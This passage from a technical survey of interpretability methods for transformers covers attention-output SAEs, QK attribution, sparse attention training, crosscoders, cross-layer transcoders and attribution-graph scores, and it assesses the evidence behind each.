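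Much of the reduction comes from the output matrix, which strongly shrinks some directions of the joined head outputs. This affects whether to train an SAE before or after the matrix. The squared error weights directions differently in the two places, and after the matrix many directions contribute little to it. This is a reason to doubt the expectation of Kissane and colleagues that an SAE would find the same features in both places because the matrix is linear.

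A new SAE usually starts with randomly oriented features, many of which point largely in directions where attention outputs barely vary. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction loss updates only the features with the $k$ largest activations, so a feature that never gets into the top $k$ may never move to a more useful direction. Wang and colleagues found that across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead features, defined as features that never activate over 10 million tokens. The last two MLP layers also had low effective rank and many dead features. The study doesn't establish the exact cause, and competition between features may also contribute.

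Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only the starting point:

1. Apply SVD to a large sample of activations, and keep the strongest directions as the columns of a matrix $V$.
2. Create a random decoder $W_D$ and project its features onto those directions by replacing it with $W_DVV^\top$.
3. Start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, then train as usual.

With about 33,000 features, the new starting point nearly eliminated dead features and slightly improved reconstruction. With a million features, a standard TopK SAE for the middle attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B had 87% dead features. The new starting point reduced this but still left many, and the proportion fell below 1% only when Wang and colleagues also switched to SparseAdam. This optimiser updates a feature only when it receives a gradient, so old momentum can't keep changing inactive features.

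An SAE with fewer dead features is not always better. With a million features, adding a loss term to keep features active left fewer of them dead than using the new starting point alone, but the reconstructions were less accurate and the revived features contributed little.

The method also greatly reduced the number of unused heads in Lorsa. For Lorsa, Wang and colleagues initialized each group of heads in the active subspaces of one original head and copied that head's query and key weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. An earlier test by He and colleagues suggests that the subspace matters more, because starting from the original query and key weights lowered the unexplained variance by only 0.1 points, but that test didn't count unused heads. OpenMOSS now recommends both changes for training Lorsa.

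### Convex codes from recorded attention

Fel and colleagues proposed using attention weights and head outputs to find the convex parts of a representation. No published method seems to do this yet, although related work may exist under another name. The methods for extracting features from attention outputs use similar information, but none produces codes that are non-negative and sum to one within each part.

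| Method | Attention patterns | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | recorded, used to trace features after training | non-negative and sparse |
| Multitoken transcoder | recorded, combined with positive or negative coefficients | sparse at the source, positive or negative after moving |
| Lorsa | learned | the $K$ largest head activations |

Each Lorsa head's activation is a convex combination of the numbers it reads from the source tokens. The weights in this combination are Lorsa's own rather than the model's, and the activations of different heads do not have to sum to one.

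A direct implementation could record each head's output separately and fit a set of archetypes to it, with codes that sum to one. This would avoid the ambiguity of the hexagon and test whether one fixed set of archetypes can describe a head's outputs on many inputs. Convex mixtures may not be enough, however, because many features in multitoken transcoders attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and a convex mixture of the two tokens' values can't represent that difference.

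## Can features explain where attention looks?

Most of the methods so far record a head's attention weights and treat them as constants. They can trace what the head copied and from which token, but they can't explain why it attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". With fixed weights, the explanation is that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", which leaves out how it picked that word from all the others.

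Features can explain a single attention score exactly, because the scores that enter the softmax have a simple form. They explain the resulting attention weight less completely, because it also depends on every other token's score.

### From one score to pairs of features

If the query and key matrices are merged into one matrix $M$, the score between reading token $i$ and source token $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i M x_j^\top, \qquad M = \frac{W_QW_K^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

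This expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each token's vector when the other stays fixed. Suppose a dictionary rewrites each vector as $x_i = \sum_a f_a(x_i)\,d_a + e_i$, where $f_a$ is the activation of feature $a$, $d_a$ is its direction, and $e_i$ contains the bias and the reconstruction error. Substituting this on both sides and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\,f_b(x_j)\,\big(d_a M d_b^\top\big) + \text{terms containing } e_i \text{ or } e_j .$$

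Each term in the sum is the product of the activation of a query feature at the reading token, the activation of a key feature at the source token, and a number that measures how well the two features match in this head. The match depends only on the weights and the dictionary, except that many current models use rotary position embeddings, which make $M$ depend on the tokens' positions as well. With 100 active features on each token, the sum has 10,000 terms, so it is useful only if a few of them dominate.

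Suppose the second "Aunt" has two active features, "title before a name" with activation 2 and "sad mood" with activation 1. "Sally" also has two, "name of an aunt or uncle" with activation 3 and "first name" with activation 1. The table shows invented matches and the resulting contributions.

| Query feature | Key feature | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| title before a name (2) | name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
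| title before a name (2) | first name (1) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| sad mood (1) | name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0 | 0 |
| sad mood (1) | first name (1) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The score is 3.6, and most of it comes from a single pair.

### A score matters only relative to its competitors

How much attention "Sally" receives with a score of 3.6 depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose the text also mentions a friend called Tom, and "Tom" activates only "first name", at 1. Its score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If these are the only two candidates, "Sally" receives $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95% of the attention. If the text mentions Uncle Bob instead of Tom, and "Bob" has the same activations as "Sally", both names score 3.6 and each receives half the attention. The largest pair still contributes 3.0 to the score for "Sally", but it no longer gives "Sally" an advantage because it contributes the same amount to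 the score for "Bob".

A comparison between two source tokens avoids this problem, because the softmax denominator cancels:

$$\log\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{il}} = s_{ij}-s_{il} .$$

Feature pairs can therefore explain exactly why a head attended more to token $j$ than to token $l$. The analyst still has to choose a relevant token $l$ for the comparison, and a long text may contain thousands of candidates.

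*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits queries and keys into an average part and a token-specific part, which divides the attention score into four terms. If the average key is the same for every token, the two terms that contain it shift all of a reading token's scores equally and do not affect the softmax output. Of the other two terms, one depends only on the source token and the other depends on both tokens. In one example text, the interactions between active features were quite sparse, with one pair interacting much more strongly than the rest.

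Another approach simulates how features compete for attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes scores between SAE features from the weights and applies a softmax across all the key features. But in a real text, attention is divided among tokens, and each token has many active features. A feature that receives high attention in the simulation can therefore receive little in a real text because of the other features present.

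### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer, expanded attention scores into feature pairs, and sorted the pairs by size. They call this QK attribution. To find out which heads were worth examining, they also calculated how much each head contributes to the effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ in the next layer:

$$f_s f_t\,\big(d_s W_V^h W_O^h d_t^\top\big)\,a^h_{ts} .$$

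This "head loading" links why a head attends to a token with what it then copies. It also adds heads to attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another on a single prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" appeared to combine two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to edit about 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

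An attention head can attend to a token because several pairs of features match. For "Aunt Mary Sue", a "Mary" feature on the query side matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side. Aunt and uncle features also matched each other. The cross terms between these two sets of features were weak.

The method also helped explain how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The relevant heads attended to "correct answer" features on the right option, more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing those features on the right option and adding them to wrong ones. They could not fully trace how the model identified the correct option, because SAE reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

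The most surprising case was the question of whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted, and "discordance heads", which did so when they did not. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this. Banana and yellow together raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while banana and red had the opposite effect. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

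Holding attention fixed would have hidden this mechanism. For both colours, the features that supplied information from "banana" were fairly generic and did not make clear why only one statement seemed plausible. The two cases differed mainly in which heads carried these features.

These interventions are much better evidence than a list of plausible feature pairs. But Kamath and colleagues chose a handful of prompts for one model, so the results don't show how often QK attribution would succeed on an arbitrary prompt. The researchers also have no automatic way to find competitors whose low scores were essential to the result.

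### Singular vectors instead of a dictionary

SITH applies SVD to a head's value-output matrix. The same operation on the QK matrix gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_k}\sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(x_j\cdot v_k).$$

Each query direction $u_k$ interacts with exactly one key direction $v_k$. A head with 64-dimensional queries and keys therefore needs at most 64 terms for any pair of tokens, and requires no trained dictionary. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares these pairs to a lock and key. A head passes information strongly if the two tokens activate a matching pair and the source token also activates a direction that the value-output matrix reads.

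As with SITH, the directions are orthogonal, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly orthogonal too. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves that alignment occurs under certain conditions, assuming that activations are sums of feature directions. It then derives predictions that should hold if alignment occurs and confirms them in GPT-2 and Pythia. This support is indirect because the models' true features are unknown.

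Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a feature that a person has chosen. For each query $q$, they take one key $k^+$ that matches it on that feature and another $k^-$ that does not, keeping everything else the same. They then apply SVD to

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q^\top k^+] - \mathbb{E}[q^\top k^-],$$

with $q$ and $k$ as row vectors. The strongest singular vectors show which query and key directions the head uses to match that feature.

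Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a single attention head that had to find an item matching two hidden properties. When the head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method recovered how many each one used. Swapping both properties' coordinates between two keys moved all the attention from one key to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect. When the head had too few dimensions, the properties overlapped and the method could no longer separate them reliably. Lee and colleagues also used the method to find category features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, but they warn that a feature chosen by a person may not be a unit the model itself uses. Even in the small model, the head split the chosen properties into smaller independent parts when it had enough dimensions.

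Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn the matching pairs instead. In their "QK diagonalization", separate encoders produce query and key features, and each query feature interacts only with its own key feature. The sum of these interactions, followed by a softmax, should reproduce the model's attention pattern. When each query or key feature was a single direction, they struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately without activating many features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, including one for surnames and another for syllables in words that start with C or K. They suspect that single directions may be too simple, although poor training could also explain the result.

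The pairs can also come from the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the query and key matrices into simpler subcomponents, then writes the QK matrix as a sum over pairs of these subcomponents.

### Separating content from position in vision transformers

An image patch may attend to another because of what it shows or because of where it is. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, separate these reasons by splitting the vector for position $p$ in image $x$ into

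$$x^{(p)} = \mu + \mu_p + c_p(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all images and positions, and $\mu_p$ is the average at position $p$ minus $\mu$. The remainder $c_p(x)$ is the content.

They then apply SVD to the QK matrix and measure how strongly each singular pair responds to each part on the query and key sides. In DINOv2, some pairs connect two kinds of content, such as an ear and a snout. Others connect two positions, such as the top and bottom of the image, or a position and a kind of content, such as the left side and a face.

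Doshi and colleagues compared DINOv2-B with a supervised vision transformer of the same depth and width on 5,000 ImageNet images. They measured each interaction's "energy", the squared size of its contribution to the scores.

| Measure | Supervised model | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of energy | content with content | content with content |
| Energy in content-position interactions | lower | higher in every layer |
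| Singular pairs that carry content interactions | fewer, with energy concentrated in some | many |
| Positional vectors | nearly a line by layer 5 | a two-dimensional grid in all layers |

In both models, most singular pairs specialised in one kind of interaction. In DINOv2, content also changed more from layer to layer. Doshi and colleagues propose that DINOv2 is better at recognising whole shapes because it keeps the spatial grid while enriching content. This is plausible, but they compared only one model of each kind and did not intervene on either. The models also differ in patch size and training data.

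The division between content and position is somewhat artificial. "Content" is whatever varies between images at one position, so it can include combinations of the two, such as a face on the left side. The failure of linear classifiers to recover position from the content vectors is weak evidence of a clean separation, because subtracting $\mu_p$ gives every position the same average, which removes most of what a linear classifier could use. The energies also describe scores before the softmax, so they include interactions with the average key that can't affect attention.

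### Rules for attention features

Feature pairs can also produce rules that apply beyond a single prompt. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) trains an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and describes each output feature in terms of features entering the layer. A key feature's value score measures how much it raises the output feature when the head attends to it. An attention score measures how well a query feature matches that key feature.

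| Rule | How it works | Example from the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | The head attends to a key feature that raises the output feature | Active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier |
| Absence | Another key feature attracts the attention but does not raise the output feature | Active at "com" after "://", unless "twitter" also appears |
| Counting | The head spreads its attention, so the number of occurrences matters | More active when "games" appears several times |

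Absence rules follow directly from the softmax, which makes tokens compete for attention. The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, so it suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://", which has a value score of 0.119. A person reading texts where the feature is active would probably miss this rule, because those texts tend not to contain the distracting word. For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues placed one to four copies of a distracting word before the text, and the average activation fell further with each copy.

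Their input dictionary has 24,576 features and therefore about 604 million possible query-key pairs. To extract skip-gram rules for one output feature, they narrow these down as follows:

1. Take the 100 key features with the highest value scores.
2. For each one, take the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs by the product of their two scores, or by how strongly the output feature responds to a small change in the pair's attention score.
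4. Predict that the output feature is active if the text contains any of the highest-ranked pairs.

Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Ranking by response found more of the active cases with fewer rules but produced more false alarms. Accuracy fell in later layers, where features also needed more rules.

The test was fairly easy. It compared each feature's strongest activations with random texts where the feature was inactive, so it contained few near misses. It also did not account for how strongly a feature activated, and a set of rules that never predicted any activity scored perfect precision. It is also unclear how common absence rules are, because Friedman and colleagues report in different places that over a quarter, over a third and a majority of features have a distractor. A feature that needs a hundred rules may still be hard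 to understand, even if the rules are accurate.

### Training a model to attend to less

Instead of explaining a complicated attention pattern, researchers can train the model to use a simpler one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every connection between a reading token and a source token in a head. The gate is open with probability

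$$P(\text{open}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}} .$$

A closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero after the softmax. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near a chosen target. Unlike a softmax weight, the gate depends on the connection's own score, not on competing scores. The softmax still determines the strength of each open connection.

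After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible connections and the larger OLMo-7B used 0.44%. Prediction quality fell slightly. Draye and colleagues set a target loss of 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48 originally, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. These targets correspond to increases of about 2% and 4% in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. OLMo largely kept its performance on several standard benchmarks.

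The sparse models were easier to analyse. Draye and colleagues counted the components needed to account for 90% of one feature's effect on another in GPT-2. Averaged over ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

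But these explanations describe the sparsely trained model, and the original may work differently. On two tasks, only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. For individual connections within matching heads, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Sparse training is therefore more useful for someone willing to deploy the modified model than for someone who needs to explain the original.

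### The older debate over attention as explanation

Before researchers decomposed attention scores into features, they argued about whether attention weights explained a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. They mainly tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers.

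In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. An alternative set of weights is less relevant if the model could not readily produce it. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones.

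Decomposing scores into features largely answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, because it uses the model's own query and key matrices. But it does not show that attention to a token affected the prediction. A head can put nearly all its attention weight on a token and still copy almost nothing from it if the token's projected value is close to zero. Head loadings measure part of this effect, and interventions can test it more directly.

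Jain and Wallace's concern about alternative explanations also applies to features. With the error terms included, the expansion of an attention score is exact for any dictionary, even a random one, so its exactness is not evidence that the model uses the named features. The ambiguity of a post hoc dictionary also makes the explanation of attention ambiguous.

Draye and colleagues' sparse models are a newer example, with attention patterns that differ from the original model's but similar performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection doesn't apply to them, because each model computes its patterns with its own trained parameters. Models can therefore perform similarly without similar attention, though the original model's attention may still explain its own predictions.

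## What do activations from intermediate layers add?

Attribution through attention layers stops at the first MLP. It can continue if a sparse network learns to imitate each MLP from activations recorded before and after it. The sparse network's features then become steps in a chain from the prompt to the prediction. Activations from many layers can also help show whether a feature found at layer 5 is the same as one found at layer 9. These methods explain more of a prediction than a dictionary for one layer can, but they may describe some features of the sparse network that the model doesn't have.

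### One dictionary for many layers

A feature that enters the residual stream often stays there, so SAEs trained separately on each layer keep finding it again. A crosscoder avoids this by giving each token a single sparse code for all the layers. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, give the equations, which in row-vector form are

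$$z = S\Big(\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} x_\ell E_\ell + b\Big)\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = zD_\ell + c_\ell .$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$, $E_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ are the encoder and decoder for that layer, $b$ and $c_\ell$ are biases, and $S$ keeps only the largest entries. Training minimises the squared error averaged over tokens and over the $L$ layers:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,\|x_\ell-\hat{x}_\ell\|_2^2 .$$

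A crosscoder feature can have a different direction at each layer, but it has only one activation per token. This works well if the feature persists while its direction changes, but less well if the model refines the feature gradually, as BERT does with "left" used as a verb. The encoder can identify "left" as a verb from the later layers, and the crosscoder can then include this in its reconstruction of the earlier ones. The shared activations can therefore merge stages that the model computes separately, and they don't show which came first.

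Demou and colleagues also question whether ordinary crosscoder features depend on many layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. For each feature, they set each layer's input to zero in turn and measured the average relative change in the feature's activation. They define functional coherence as the sum of these changes divided by the largest one, so it ranges from 1 to 8. If three layers cause changes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 and the others cause none, the coherence is 1.2/0.6 = 2. The average for Pythia-410M was about 2, but the same ratio computed from the lengths of the decoder vectors, a more common check, was above 7.

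Low functional coherence isn't necessarily a fault. If a feature persists in the residual stream, the encoder needs to read it only once, however many layers the decoder writes it to. The measure shows where the crosscoder gets its information, which may differ from where the model stores it.

### Factorised masked crosscoders

Demou and colleagues' own design, the fmxcoder, makes two changes. An ordinary crosscoder learns independent weights for every layer, but an fmxcoder builds them from shared factors. The encoder weight for coordinate $j$, feature $i$ and layer $\ell$ is

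$$E_{ji\ell} = \text{Tr}(A_j B_i C_\ell),$$

where $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_\ell$ are small learned matrices and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The decoder has the same form. An update to $B_i$ changes feature $i$ at every layer together. The second change is masking, which hides each layer's activation from the encoder with a probability of 5% during training. The fmxcoder still has to reconstruct the hidden layers, so it is penalised for features that rely on one layer alone.

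The table compares crosscoders that each have 16,384 features. The F1 scores are averages over six text classification tasks. The last two columns count the features that GPT-4o-mini judged to represent a meaning rather than a surface pattern such as punctuation.

| Model | SAE, F1 | Crosscoder, F1 | Factorised only, F1 | Factorised and masked, F1 | Semantic features, crosscoder | Semantic features, factorised and masked |
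|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 399 | 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 405 | 3,319 |

Both versions also reconstructed activations better than ordinary crosscoders, with 25% to 50% less squared error. These gains are large but don't seem to come from features that depend on more layers. On Pythia-410M, functional coherence doubled only when Demou and colleagues combined factorisation with masking. Factorisation alone left it near 2, yet gave the best F1 score on all four models. Masking pushes directly towards higher coherence, so the increase is not independent evidence that the features are better. Demou and colleagues trained each version once, and they warn that GPT-4o-mini does not always distinguish meaning from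 surface patterns.

### Imitating an MLP

A crosscoder describes what several layers contain, but not how one layer computes its output from its input. A transcoder addresses this question for an MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a paper on a software library for training transcoders, describe an encoder and a decoder much like an SAE's:

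$$z_\ell = \sigma(h_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}} + b^\ell), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = z_\ell W^\ell_{\text{dec}} + c^\ell .$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the input to the MLP, and $\sigma$ is an activation function that leaves few features active. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs its own input, this model is trained to predict the MLP's real output $m_\ell$ by minimising $\|m_\ell-\hat{m}_\ell\|_2^2$. The loss usually includes a penalty on feature activity unless $\sigma$ already fixes the number of active features.

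An SAE on the MLP's output can show that the output contains a feature, but not what in the input produced it. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector that determines which inputs activate it and a decoder vector that determines what it adds to the residual stream. Both vectors are the same for every prompt, so an analyst can take the dot product of one feature's decoder vector and a later feature's encoder vector to see how strongly the first would activate the second at the same token, ignoring normalisation.

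With a separate transcoder for each layer, the duplicates remain. If five MLPs all strengthen the same feature, it appears as five nodes in a graph. Draye and colleagues note that graphs can grow to hundreds of nodes, partly for this reason. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, let a feature read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

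$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell\le \ell'} z_\ell W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell'} + c^{\ell'}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_{\ell'}\|m_{\ell'}-\hat{m}_{\ell'}\|_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

One feature can then replace all five duplicates. Unlike a crosscoder, a CLT also preserves the order of layers, because each feature uses no information from layers after the one it reads.

The number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the depth. A model with 16 layers needs 136 of them, compared with 16 for separate transcoders. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. Its encoders and decoders have about 20 billion weights in total, far more than Llama 3.2 1B itself. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

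### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph uses transcoders to explain one prediction on one prompt. The construction has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record its attention weights, its normalisation divisors and the active transcoder features at every token.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder. At every layer and token, add an error node, which holds the fixed vector $m_\ell-\hat{m}_\ell$, so that the total equals the original output.
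3. Hold the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values. The path from one feature's decoder to another's encoder is now linear.
4. Compute the edge from each source feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ as
$$a_s\, d_s\, J_{st}\, g_t^\top ,$$
where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder vector, $g_t$ is the target's encoder vector, and $J_{st}$ is the linear map between the two places. For a CLT, add these products over all the layers to which the source writes. Token embeddings and error nodes get edges in the same way, with their own vectors in place of $a_s d_s$.
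5. Add edges to the logit of the predicted token, and remove nodes and edges with little influence on it.

The map $J_{st}$ includes attention heads and the residual stream but not the other features, which have their own edges. Before pruning, the edges into a feature sum to its value before the activation function, apart from biases.

This accounting is exact for any dictionary, like the expansion of an attention score, because the error nodes contain whatever the transcoders miss. The important quantity is the share of influence that passes through features rather than error nodes.

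### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues defined two scores to answer it. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, restate the definitions. First take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total for all edges into the same node:

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'}|A_{v,u'}|}, \qquad B = \hat{A}+\hat{A}^2+\hat{A}^3+\cdots .$$

The entry $B_{t,u}$ is the total influence of node $u$ on the logit $t$ over paths of every length. The replacement score is the sum of $B_{t,e}$ over all token embeddings $e$, which is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the logit without starting at an error node. The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. If $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that does not come from errors, then

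$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

where $v$ runs over the features and the logit, and the logit itself has a weight of one.

Suppose that three nodes lead to the logit: an embedding E, an early error node R, and a later feature F.

| Edge | Effect | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| E to F | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| R to F | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| F to logit | 3.0 | 0.75 |
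| R to logit | −1.0 | 0.25 |

The embedding's influence is 0.75 · 0.80 = 0.6, and the error's is 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.20 = 0.4. The replacement score is therefore 0.6. Completeness is (1 · 0.75 + 0.75 · 0.80)/(1 + 0.75), or about 0.77.

Completeness is usually higher than the replacement score because partly explained steps still count toward it. A small error at every step lowers the replacement score much more. If each node gets 90% of its input from non-error nodes, only about 59% of the influence along a five-step path is free of errors.

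Neither score measures how much the errors change the prediction. In the example, the logit is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. Removing R would reduce feature F from 2.0 to 1.6 and F's effect on the logit from 3.0 to 2.4, but it would also remove R's direct effect of −1.0. These two changes partly cancel, so the logit would rise by only 0.4, even though R has 40% of the influence.

Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, and their best one had a replacement score of 0.62 and completeness of 0.90 on a different set of prompts. In that model, almost two-fifths of the influence on a typical prediction began at error nodes, which cannot be interpreted. Draye and colleagues tried training on the replacement score itself, but the results were unstable and noisy,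 so they still train on reconstruction error as a substitute.

### Giving harder layers more features

Cross-Layer TopK is designed to reduce the errors by distributing active features better across layers. Anthropic's CLTs give each feature a learned activation threshold (JumpReLU) and penalize activity, which makes it hard to predict how many features will end up active. A TopK rule fixes the number, but the simplest version allows the same number in every layer. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed 10 active features in each of Qwen3-8B-Base's 36 layers, the unexplained variance ranged from less than 4% in the last layer to more than 40% in layers 15 to 19.

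Cross-Layer TopK combines the features of all layers in one ranking and keeps the 360 with the highest scores for each token. The score of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$\max(z_i^\ell,0)\;\big\|[w_i^{\ell\to\ell};\,w_i^{\ell\to\ell+1};\dots;\,w_i^{\ell\to L}]\big\|_2 ,$$

where $z_i^\ell$ is the feature's value before selection and the $w$ vectors are everything it can write, joined end to end. Most of layers 10 to 22 received between 12 and 14 active features, and the last layer averaged 0.9.

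| CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK with 10 features per layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One budget for a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The version with a shared budget for each batch did slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK during training. But a single prompt has no batch to share a budget with, so this version needs fixed thresholds after training, and these turned out too high. Cross-Layer TopK needs no thresholds, and its fixed total also allowed a sparse calculation that sped up each training step by a factor of 2.9.

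The improvement over the simple TopK rule is small for reconstruction and somewhat larger for replacement, but reconstruction gets worse in the last nine layers. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the graph scores over 100 prompts but do not report how much the scores varied.

Larger dictionaries would reduce unexplained variance only slowly. In tests with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, doubling the number of features reduced it by about 11% of its value. If this trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

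### The same output by another route

A CLT can reconstruct MLP outputs perfectly without computing them as the model does. Suppose the first MLP turns "Lisbon" into "Portugal", and the second reads "Portugal" and adds "Portuguese". A CLT can imitate both with one "Lisbon" feature that writes "Portugal" to the first output and "Portuguese" to the second. The pressure for sparsity favours this solution because it uses one active feature, while copying the model's two steps needs two. The graph then shows "Lisbon" leading directly to "Portuguese" and omits the intermediate "Portugal" step.

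Lange and colleagues make this kind of criticism in a 2026 post, with the claim in its title that CLTs "are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits". Zhuo and colleagues cite the post for its observation that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. Their own CLT fits this observation, since it activates 13.8 features in layer 3, more than that layer's low error would suggest, and its earlier features reconstruct part of the last layers' outputs. Shorter routes also avoid some error nodes, so they could raise the replacement score without making the graph more faithful.

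A good reason to let features write across layers is that several MLPs may contribute to the same feature in parallel, and a graph that treats this as one step is then simpler and more accurate. Zhuo and colleagues report that Ameisen and colleagues found sparser and more interpretable circuits with CLTs than with separate transcoders. But false shortcuts would also make a graph sparser, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the CLTs found real cross-layer features. Separate transcoders can't take this kind of shortcut, since each feature writes only to its own layer.

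Intervening on the original model is a better test. In the example, if a researcher removed "Portugal" from the residual stream between the two MLPs, the model would stop predicting "Portuguese", whereas the CLT graph implies that nothing would change. Shi and colleagues similarly hold that, for feature methods in general, researchers must intervene on a feature and measure what changes before they can claim to explain a network's computation.

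### Graphs that include attention

Draye and colleagues list fixed attention weights as a limitation of their library and plan to address it with the earlier sparse post-training method for attention.

Complete replacement models replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. OpenMOSS combined transcoders with Lorsa, its wide, sparse imitation of an attention layer. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with Lorsa heads as nodes next to the transcoder features. For each head, the interface lists the query features, key features and pairs of the two that contribute most to its attention, so a user can follow the information and see why it moved.

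These graphs depend on more substitutes, and each can add error or compute its output differently from the component it replaces. Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, so an accurate explanation of a Lorsa head might not explain the original head. Neuronpedia's description doesn't include replacement or completeness scores.

### Residual replacement in vision transformers

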